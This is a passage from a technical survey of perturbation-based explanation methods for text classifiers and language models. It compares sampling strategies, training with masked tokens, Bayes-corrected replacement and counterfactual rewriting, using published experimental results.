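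An experiment with census data demonstrated this. A neural network was trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the people. With independent sampling, the importance of sex dropped to zero, but with conditional sampling it stayed about the same.

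Janzing and colleagues could reply that zero is correct because the new model no longer responds to that input. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the predictions had become fairer. The two sides are answering different questions, just as Chen and colleagues' rejected loan applicant and biologist wanted different things from an explanation.

Frye and colleagues' other argument is closer to the worry about broken sentences. Independent sampling combines values that never occur together, and nobody knows how a neural network will respond to such combinations. Frye and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which 20 features normally agree, apart from some noise, but the first five disagree with the rest in outliers. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so the explanation should rank those five features highest. With independent sampling, it failed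 to do so in a quarter of cases with the least noise and two thirds with the most, because mixing values from different data points created combinations that looked like outliers. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors.

This is strong evidence that unnatural inputs can distort Shapley values, although Frye and colleagues judged correctness by how they had generated the data. An outlier detector could in principle rely more on some other feature, and a faithful explanation would then have to rank that feature higher.

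### The same dispute in text

Suppose a classifier checks only for "superb", and a review contains "truly superb". When "superb" is removed, BERT may be more likely to restore it if "truly" is still there. Conditional Shapley values would then give "truly" some credit, although the classifier ignores it. Independent sampling would avoid this but produce stranger sentences. In Lu's example, independent sampling completes "most new movies have" with the end of another review, giving "most new movies have an extraordinary bore".

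Lu compared the two kinds of sampling for BERT classifiers on five datasets, replacing 10% to 50% of the words with padding to measure how well each explanation had identified the influential ones. Independent sampling did better on SST-2, Yelp reviews and SNLI. Conditional sampling did better on SNIPS, a set of commands for voice assistants, and 20Newsgroup, a set of online discussions sorted by topic. But it beat ordinary independent sampling there only with Lu's reweighting, which favours uninformative replacements, so the comparison was not equal.

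The reweighting multiplies the prediction for each replacement by a number between 0 and 1 but doesn't divide by the sum of these numbers, so a word can get a nonzero relevance even if it doesn't affect the classifier's output. For example, if the output is 0.9 with or without the word and the multiplier is 0.5, the word's relevance is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, when it should be zero.

Conditional sampling improved considerably after Lu trained BERT further on texts from each dataset, so some of its poor results may come from an unsuitable language model rather than from conditioning. Comparing the explanations with a human ranking doesn't show which method is better, because neither method agreed with it much. On 83 reviews from SST-2, the average rank correlation with one researcher's judgement was 0.097 for independent sampling and 0.115 for conditional sampling.

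## Can the classifier be trained to accept missing words?

Language-model replacement changes the text to suit the classifier. The opposite remedy is to leave the gaps in the text and train the classifier on texts with gaps, so that they are no longer off-distribution. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training, since a text with words missing is a version of the input that never occurred. It works as follows:

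1. Take a batch of labelled training texts.
2. Copy each text, and choose at random whether the copy keeps 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens.
3. Choose the tokens to keep at random, and remove the others in the same way that the explanations will remove them later.
4. Give the copy the same label as the complete text.
5. Train the classifier on the originals and the copies together.

During training, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" might be cut to "thin superb" and keep the label "positive". The classifier's output for a text with missing words then depends mostly on what it learned from data. Hase and colleagues hope this will correct social misalignment, though they don't claim that it removes all influence of the random seed.

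The training lowers accuracy only slightly. Three of the six datasets are new to this report: BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, FEVER has claims to check against a document, and Evidence Inference has questions about clinical trials.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, counterfactual training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 85.84% | 85.08% | −0.76 |
| BoolQ | 74.16% | 73.76% | −0.40 |
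| FEVER | 89.66% | 89.72% | +0.06 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81% | 57.35% | −1.46 |
| SST-2 | 92.89% | 92.43% | −0.46 |
| MultiRC | 68.96% | 67.76% | −1.20 |

The average loss is 0.7 points. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of training overlap on every dataset, but five of the six changes are losses, so the loss is probably real.

The copies are a poor match for single-word occlusion. The classifier is trained on complete texts and on copies missing at least half their tokens, but never on a text with one gap. A 20-token review with one token missing still has 95% of its tokens. The classifier may well learn from the harder cases how to handle this easier one, but Hase and colleagues' robustness test removes at least a fifth of the tokens.

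### Five ways to remove a token

That test also compared methods of removal. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of SNLI and SST-2, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from new texts in five ways:

- setting the attention mask to 0
- inserting the mask token
- setting the embedding to zeros
- deleting the token
- averaging the predictions over ten texts in which a language model had filled the gaps

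Each method took away the same tokens, and therefore the same information, so Hase and colleagues attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the classifier.

The attention mask and the mask token did best. The table gives the largest lead that the better of these two had over the third-best method at any level of removal:

| Classifier | SNLI | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
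| BERT | 1.61 points | 2.42 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 points | 4.72 points |

All four leads are statistically significant. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token for classifiers with ordinary training. Ordinary training for a task doesn't include the mask token, but BERT and RoBERTa were trained on it extensively in their initial training and apparently retained what they learned.

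Language-model replacement was regularly more than 10 points below the best method. This is surprising, because with a perfect language model and an optimal classifier, averaging the classifier's predictions over the replacements would give the best possible prediction from the remaining words. Hase and colleagues also tried 25, 50 and 100 samples and found that 10 worked slightly better, so too few samples can't be the reason. A more likely cause is that BERT had to fill in up to 80% of a text without further training on the task's texts.

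The comparison was also unfair to replacement. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and combined the ten predictions by vote. With half the tokens removed, the probability that a given word is missing from all ten versions is about 0.001, so together the versions contain nearly the whole text. Replacement was too slow for this, so they used only one set of tokens per text. Some of the 10 points must come from this lack of voting, but the published comparison doesn't show how many.

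None of this counts for much against OLM, which fills one gap at a time.

Counterfactual training had a much larger effect than the choice of method. For BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, and the four methods tested (all except replacement, which required too much computation to use in training) then performed almost equally well. The only clear remaining difference was 2.23 points between the attention mask and zero embeddings, with 80% of the tokens removed.

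### Does the label still fit a nearly empty text?

A review reduced to "thin superb" is weak evidence that the original was positive, and one reduced to "the" is no evidence. Training the classifier on such reduced reviews with their original labels might seem to teach it to guess.

It does, but the training rewards guesses with the right degree of confidence. Suppose that 100 copies contain only the word "superb", and that 90 of them come from positive reviews. A classifier that assigns "positive" a probability p to this fragment has a total training loss of

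−90 · ln p − 10 · ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.9. The classifier does best by reporting how often such fragments come from positive reviews. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove the general result for a network trained on random subsets of the features: at the optimum, its output is the true probability of each class given the features it can see.

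In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), Vafa, Blei and colleagues tested the effect of training small networks with missing inputs. The training data were strings of 17 random binary digits, each followed by its majority digit. If only three digits are visible and all are 1, the probability that 1 is the majority digit is 0.79. When only a few digits were visible, the predictions of a network trained on complete strings didn't reflect this kind of uncertainty, while those of a network trained with random digits missing did.

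Counterfactual training thus has the same target as language-model replacement, but learns it directly from labels. It can also share replacement's weakness of giving almost no relevance to a word that the other words imply. For example, a classifier trained with gaps may learn to recognise hot air balloons from "air balloons", so "hot" gets almost no relevance. After counterfactual training, though, the low score at least describes the classifier correctly, because it can classify the text without the word.

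A real network only approximates the optimum, and training on fragments may make it rely on weak cues. Suppose "plot" is slightly more common in negative reviews. A classifier trained only on complete reviews gains little from using the word, because stronger evidence is nearly always available, but one that is often given "plot" alone has to use it. None of these studies checked whether such weak cues then influence predictions on complete texts.

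There is also some disagreement about what a classifier should output for an empty text. If 70% of the training reviews are positive, training with the loss above pushes the predicted probability of "positive" towards 0.70. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, instead want equal probabilities for all classes, because they think an empty input should not lead to any classification. Their classifier of DNA sequences met this standard only after they applied the mask a second time, to the network's output for each token. The choice affects the explanation, because every relevance is measured against the output for a text with something missing.

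### Classifiers built to support masking

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train the classifier on texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. They leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask each token with that probability. A 20-token sentence in that half is equally likely to have any number of masked tokens from 0 to 20, so the chance that it has exactly one is about 1 in 21.

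RoBERTa classifiers trained this way lost no accuracy on intact texts in 16 datasets. However, they needed up to about twice as much training, and the larger version sometimes failed to learn two artificial question-answering tasks. When a text is completely masked, only its length is left, so a classifier can't be expected to do better than always choosing the most common class. The classifiers trained this way did about that well, while ordinary ones did worse.

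Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test on the networks' internal representations to check whether masked texts were unfamiliar to the networks. Only the classifiers trained with masks passed consistently. Their reference texts also had random masks, so passing means that masking the words an explanation ranks highest produces representations similar to those produced by masking words at random. A test of this kind can't prove that an input is familiar to the network.

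Madsen and colleagues then masked the top-ranked tokens step by step, recomputing the explanation each time, and measured how far accuracy fell below its level with random masking. On SST-2, occlusion with the mask token scored 51.6 on this measure and Integrated Gradients 31.8. They conclude that occlusion gives more faithful explanations, but their measure masks tokens just as occlusion does, which favors occlusion in the same way that Pham and colleagues' tests favored plain deletion. Even so, the two methods scored almost the same on one of the question-answering tasks, at 40.2 and 40.3. Madsen and colleagues didn't run the measure on ordinary classifiers because they consider it invalid there, so the study doesn't show that the training made occlusion any better.

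Vafa and colleagues do have a before-and-after comparison, for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When GPT-2 sees only the word "the", anywhere but at the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". Further training with random words missing removed this fault. Vafa and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of words that was enough for GPT-2's prediction, using prompts that mention, for example, a country, digress for a sentence, and end just before the name of its capital. They started with the last word and kept adding whichever word helped most:

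| | GPT-2 as released | GPT-2 trained with gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of tokens in the explanation | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Explanations that include the key word, such as the country | 100% | 100% |
| Explanations with nothing from the digression | 30% | 43% |

The digression didn't affect the predictions in these examples, so explanations that leave it out are better. This improvement is better evidence for training with missing words than a higher score on a masking measure, although more than half of the explanations still included irrelevant words.

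### A different model

All these explanations describe the classifier that was trained on text with missing words, so they are about the right model if the developer deploys that classifier. Training a new classifier this way doesn't explain why one already in use rejected a complaint.

Classifiers trained with missing words can get different explanation scores from ordinary classifiers, even when the two are equally accurate. Hase and colleagues searched for explanations by trying many random sets of words and keeping the best. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the best sets, where higher is better, fell from 0.558 for ordinary classifiers to 0.316 for those trained with missing words. On SNLI, sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −0.015 to 0.154. They argue that the ordinary classifiers' scores were too good, because it is easy to find a strange text that pushes a classifier's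 confidence to 0 or 1 if it wasn't trained on such texts. That is plausible, but training with missing words may also make a classifier rely on more of the words in a text. If so, some of the difference in scores comes from a change in the classifier itself.

Jethani and colleagues deliberately use a second model, EVAL-X, only to evaluate explanations. They train it on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. EVAL-X can expose explanations that encode the answer in the choice of features. In one case, a network selected a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit, and a partner network trained alongside it identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, because the pixel's position had become a code for the digit. EVAL-X had not learned the code and was right 11.4% of the time from the same pixels, close to chance for ten digits. A classifier retrained on the selected pixels,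 as in ROAR, could have learned the code.

EVAL-X does share another of ROAR's weaknesses: as Hase and colleagues object, it may not show whether the original model used the selected features.

### Correcting the output instead

One can adjust a deployed classifier's outputs without changing the network. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) argues that explanations become biased when a model is badly calibrated on altered inputs, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. The paper proposes recalibrating the model on such inputs.

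Sridhar and colleagues use a linear correction to counter a model's bias towards particular classes when words are missing. They collect the model's output scores for texts with missing words and fit a correction that turns these scores into the model's own predictions for the intact texts. For a question with four possible answers, this means fitting only 20 numbers. The correction works best with a separate version for each share of missing words, and a single version for all shares usually did worse than retraining. It also needs the output scores, which some commercial models don't provide.

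The evidence that explanations improve comes mainly from brain scans, where LIME found more sufficient sets of features after the correction. For text, Sridhar and colleagues show how the correction changed the explanation of a medical answer by GPT-4o-mini. The new explanation gave more relevance to "hematuria", a telltale symptom in that question, and less to "suprapubic", which only gives a location. Sridhar and colleagues say experts would have to confirm that this is an improvement.

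A correction of this kind uses only the classifier's output, so it can't distinguish between texts that received the same output. Harbecke and Alt's imaginary classifier gives every ungrammatical sentence the same 0.90 for "negative", whether the missing word is "masterpiece" or "a". Any such correction would change both outputs to the same new value, so the two words would still have the same relevance. Replacing the missing word could give them different relevances, because the classifier would then be classifying grammatical sentences.

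## Can a left-to-right language model supply the replacements?

Harbecke points out that OLM works with any language model and suggests using several of the best ones to explain a single text. Most of the best models are now autoregressive and predict a word only from the text before it, but a replacement also has to fit the text after it.

If we remove "waste" from the review "It was a waste of time.", an autoregressive model conditions only on the preceding words, "It was a", and may well suggest "great". The classifier then receives "It was a great of time.", the kind of damaged sentence that replacement was supposed to avoid. This sentence is also misleading, because "great" will probably push the prediction towards "positive".

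### Correcting for the text on the right

An autoregressive model can still measure how well a word fits both sides, because it assigns a probability to any complete text. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(w | left, right) = p(left, w, right) / p(left, right)

The chain rule splits the numerator into p(left) · p(w | left) · p(right | left, w). Only the last two factors depend on w, so

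p(w | left, right) ∝ p(w | left) · p(right | left, w)

This is Bayes' rule. The first factor is the model's ordinary prediction, and the second is the probability that the text would continue as it does if w were in the gap. With three invented candidates for "waste", the correction works like this:

| Word in the gap | Probability given "It was a" | Probability that "of time." follows | Product | Corrected probability | Probability of "positive" |
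| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| great | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| matter | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.50 |
| waste | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.663 | 0.02 |

Each corrected probability is the product divided by 0.01809, the sum of the products. The correction lowers the average prediction over the replacements from 0.84 to 0.18 and changes the relevance of "waste" for "positive" from −0.82 to −0.16. Nearly all of the uncorrected score came from "great", which cannot be used in that position.

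The correction takes a lot of computation. One run of the model on "It was a" gives the first factor for every token in the vocabulary, but the second factor needs a separate run for each candidate. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token review takes about a million runs, while BERT needs only 20. Dropping candidates that are unlikely given the left context would save time, but a cut-off of 0.05 would remove "waste", the most likely word after the correction.

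Longer gaps are much harder to fill. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a missing sentence between "The cat was hungry." and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." The model can easily score one filling, such as "She ate a mouse.", but even a gap of five GPT-2 tokens has more than 10²³ possible fillings, too many to score them all. Hu and colleagues therefore train the model further to draw fillings in proportion to their probability in the complete text.

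### Asking or training the model to fill gaps

It would be simpler to put both sides of the gap in the prompt and ask for the missing words. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models for Interactive Radiology Report Drafting* (2026) tested this on medical reports. Giving an autoregressive model the text on the right increased the word overlap between its filling and the original by only 0.031, which could be chance. A diffusion model, which uses both sides, gained 0.109. This is one comparison in a specialised field, and larger chat models may do better.

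A left-to-right model can also be trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) moves the middle of some training texts to the end, so the model predicts it after processing both sides. The resulting models predict ordinary text as well as models trained without this change. However, *Meet in the Middle* (2023) argues that they give too much weight to the last few tokens of the context and so don't balance the two sides properly.

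In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three autoregressive models to fill gaps in text. Each training example contained a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, followed by its label and the complete text. They then altered SST-2 reviews and counted how many became more surprising to the model under test than 99% of the original reviews. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, erasing tokens made between 20% and 81% of the reviews this surprising, while filling the gaps did so for at most 11%. For a Gemma model trained on the task, no method exceeded 2.3%.

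These figures are the paper's evidence that natural text matters most for general-purpose models. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh altered at least a tenth of each review, which is usually more than one word. Their replacements were also meant to produce a different label, so averaging over them would not give the average that OLM needs.

### Averaging away a token of the prompt

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues use the Bayes correction in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* to measure how much each token of a prompt contributed to the model's response. Their score for token i is

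A(i) = log [ p(response | prompt) / Σ p(w | rest of prompt) · p(response | prompt with w in place i) ]

The sum is over the whole vocabulary. The model being explained computes both factors, and it needs only one run for each w, because the run that scores the rest of the prompt can continue through the response.

Bayes' rule also gives the score a second form:

A(i) = log [ p(token i | rest of prompt, response) / p(token i | rest of prompt) ]

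A positive score therefore means that the response makes the token easier to guess. If a token has probability 0.1 given the rest of the prompt, and adding the response raises this to 0.2, the score is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A negative score means that the response fits other tokens better. By the second form, A(i) is at most −log p(token i | rest of prompt), so a predictable token can't get a high score here either.

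Shilpika and colleagues compare the score with the entropy of the distribution over possible tokens at the same position:

S = −Σ p(w) · log p(w)

The entropy is 0 if only one token is possible and highest if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. They calculate it once given the rest of the prompt and once given the response as well, and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the response changes the distribution. To calculate a third quantity, replacement entropy, they replace the token with likely alternatives, generate a response to each version with the model, and measure how varied the responses are.

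The experiments used seven prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Tokens with scores near zero mostly had low entropy, and adding the response usually lowered the entropy further. Tokens with large positive or negative scores had higher entropy, and replacing them produced more varied responses.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the rest of the prompt makes a token almost certain, its entropy is close to zero and its score can't be far above zero. The divergence is also the negative of an average of the scores of all possible tokens, so it isn't independent evidence for the score. The replacement experiment is more informative because it uses new responses.

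GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models, had more tokens with high entropy and scores near zero than the other models. Shilpika and colleagues call these noise tokens and interpret them as a sign of poor training. But a well-trained model should produce some of them too. In one prompt, a hiker packs "a warm jacket". Many adjectives could replace "warm", and few would change what the hiker feels at the top of the mountain. A better test would compare the same model at different stages of training, which Shilpika and colleagues plan to do.

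One of their examples shows how the score can help repair a prompt. A small Llama model gave a confused answer to a prompt that began with the heading "Passage". The model splits this word in two, and the second part, "age", had a negative score. The model gave a higher probability to "entence", as in "Sentence". Changing the heading to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer, but so did "Passentence", which isn't a word. Even with the Bayes correction, the replacements are sensible only if the model's probabilities are.

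Shilpika and colleagues also compared their score with five other methods, including LIME and occlusion, and reported that it was usually either better or close behind. They used seven prompts, which is enough to show that the method works on some examples, but not how often it beats the others.

### When the response is a label

The score applies directly to classification when the response is a label such as "Positive". The probability of the response is then f(x), and the sum in the denominator is the average that OLM subtracts. The score therefore ranks the words of a review in the same order as OLM would with the same replacement probabilities.

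The log ratio and OLM give relevances of different sizes, though. For "glum" in Harbecke's review, OLM gives +0.51 for "positive" and −0.51 for "negative". The log ratio gives +0.73 and −3.3, because the probability of "negative" is 0.02 with "glum" and averages 0.53 with the replacements. These two values don't sum to zero, so the log ratio doesn't satisfy Class Zero-Sum.

The prompt can also guide the replacements without further training. If it describes the text as a film review, the model may be less likely to replace "film" with "morning".

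Using one model both to classify the text and to supply the replacements removes a source of error. The average is then the probability that the model itself assigns to the label when the word is unknown, so it no longer depends on how well BERT approximates the relevant distribution. However, comparisons between models become harder to interpret. Suppose two models both give "positive" a probability of 0.9 with the original word and 0.3 with any other. If the first model gives the original word a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9, the word's relevance, measured as a difference of probabilities, is 0.30 for the first and 0.06 for the second. A separate language model would have given them the same explanation, because the two models classify every version of the review identically.

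### Replacing part of the prompt with RoBERTa

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, avoid the left-to-right problem by letting RoBERTa, a masked language model, supply replacements for an autoregressive one. To explain why a model predicts a certain next token, their method

1. gives every token of the prompt a random score,
2. replaces a random 30% of the tokens with RoBERTa's predictions,
3. measures how far the probability of the target token falls,
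4. raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others if the probability fell, or does the reverse if it rose,
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the target stays among the model's top three predictions when RoBERTa replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

ReAGent usually did better than seven other methods on versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, across six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. These measures set parts of the tokens' embeddings to zero instead of replacing tokens the way ReAGent does, so its better scores did not come from being tested with its own kind of replacement.

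Zhao and Shan's appendix, however, gives a reason to doubt that natural replacements were responsible. It compares RoBERTa's predictions with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Higher comprehensiveness is better:

| Model | Comprehensiveness, RoBERTa | Comprehensiveness, random tokens | Average steps, RoBERTa | Average steps, random tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 354M | 2.27 | 5.58 | 244 | 4,041 |
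| GPT-2, 1.5B | 5.11 | 8.17 | 239 | 4,379 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 2.74 | 6.91 | 364 | 3,126 |
| OPT, 350M | 3.14 | 3.95 | 108 | 3,776 |
| OPT, 1.3B | 4.66 | 7.51 | 265 | 4,291 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 7.49 | 9.43 | 259 | 4,878 |

Random tokens scored higher than RoBERTa on comprehensiveness for all six models, and on sufficiency (where higher is also better in this version) for four. They also took at least eight times as many steps, which may explain the better scores. RoBERTa's clear advantage here is speed. If natural text made the explanations much more faithful, random tokens should not have done so well.

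### Rewriting the text until the label changes

A large language model can also rewrite the whole text. Most work of this kind looks for a counterfactual, which is a text as close as possible to the original that gets a different label:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d measures how different two texts are. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested five methods on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from SST-2 and 1,000 from QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. Perplexity measures how surprising the new text is to GPT-2, so lower values suggest more natural text:

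| Method | Label changed, SST-2 | Perplexity, SST-2 | Label changed, QNLI | Perplexity, QNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked directly | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked for key words first | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

HotFlip and CLOSS use the classifier's gradients to choose substitutions, and CLOSS takes its candidates from BERT. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained to write counterfactuals. Polyjuice and GPT-4 Turbo wrote more natural text than HotFlip and CLOSS, but on QNLI their edits usually failed to change the label. GPT-4 Turbo had no access to the classifier, so it had to predict which edits would change the label. It could do this well for sentiment, where the classifier mostly relies on the same words as people do.

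A search for counterfactuals shows that some edit can change the label, while OLM's average shows how much the prediction changes over likely replacements. Suppose half of the likely replacements for one word change the label, but only one in a thousand do for another word. A search can report a one-word edit in both cases, but OLM would give the first word a relevance of about 0.5 and the second about 0.001. The search can reveal that a classifier depends on "hot" in "hot air balloons", which OLM misses, but it can also flag a word whose realistic replacements hardly ever change the label. Averaging over the search's rewrites doesn't combine the two methods, because the generator chooses them for their effect on the label.

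Some studies ask a model to write counterfactuals for its own predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Asking the model to first identify the important words brought its edits closer to human highlights but made them less likely to change the prediction.

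The edit should also be small, since a completely different review would change the label too. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models asked for a counterfactual made edits that nearly always changed their prediction but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, they usually failed to change the prediction. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that a model's prediction for the edited text can depend heavily on whether the original prediction and the edit request are still in the conversation, so a fair test has to get that prediction in a new conversation.

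### When the answers vary between runs

Many commercial models return only text, and the text can differ each time. A different answer after a word is replaced may then be due to chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, handle this by comparing two sets of answers. They ask GPT-4 for synonyms of a word, collect several answers to the original prompt and to each changed prompt, and convert every answer into an embedding that represents its meaning. They then calculate the energy distance:

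E = 2 · (average distance between the two sets) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second)

If the average distance is 0.30 between the sets and 0.20 within each, E is 0.20. To test whether chance could explain such a value, the answers are shuffled between the two sets 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which E is at least as large.

Replacing a word only with synonyms tests how sensitive the classifier is to wording. If "excellent" replaces "superb" and the predictions stay the same, "superb" gets a low score, even if the prediction depends entirely on the praise. OLM would also try words with different meanings, such as "wooden".

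Rauba and colleagues average the p-values over the synonyms, which can hide an effect. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33, and the word appears to have no effect. In their medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and they conclude that the model is stable. That conclusion is too strong, because the test may have missed an effect.

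Seven models also ranked the words very differently. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. Rauba and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are sensitive to different words, but noisy scores would also produce low correlations. Repeating the test on the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

For a classifier that answers "Positive" or "Negative", the comparison is simpler, because the share of "Positive" answers estimates f(x). OLM's average needs only one answer per replacement, so we can draw a word from a language model, put it in the gap, ask the classifier once, and repeat. With 40 answers to the original review and 40 to versions with replacements, the typical error in the relevance is up to 0.11, which would be small enough to detect the effect of a word like "glum" but not most smaller effects.
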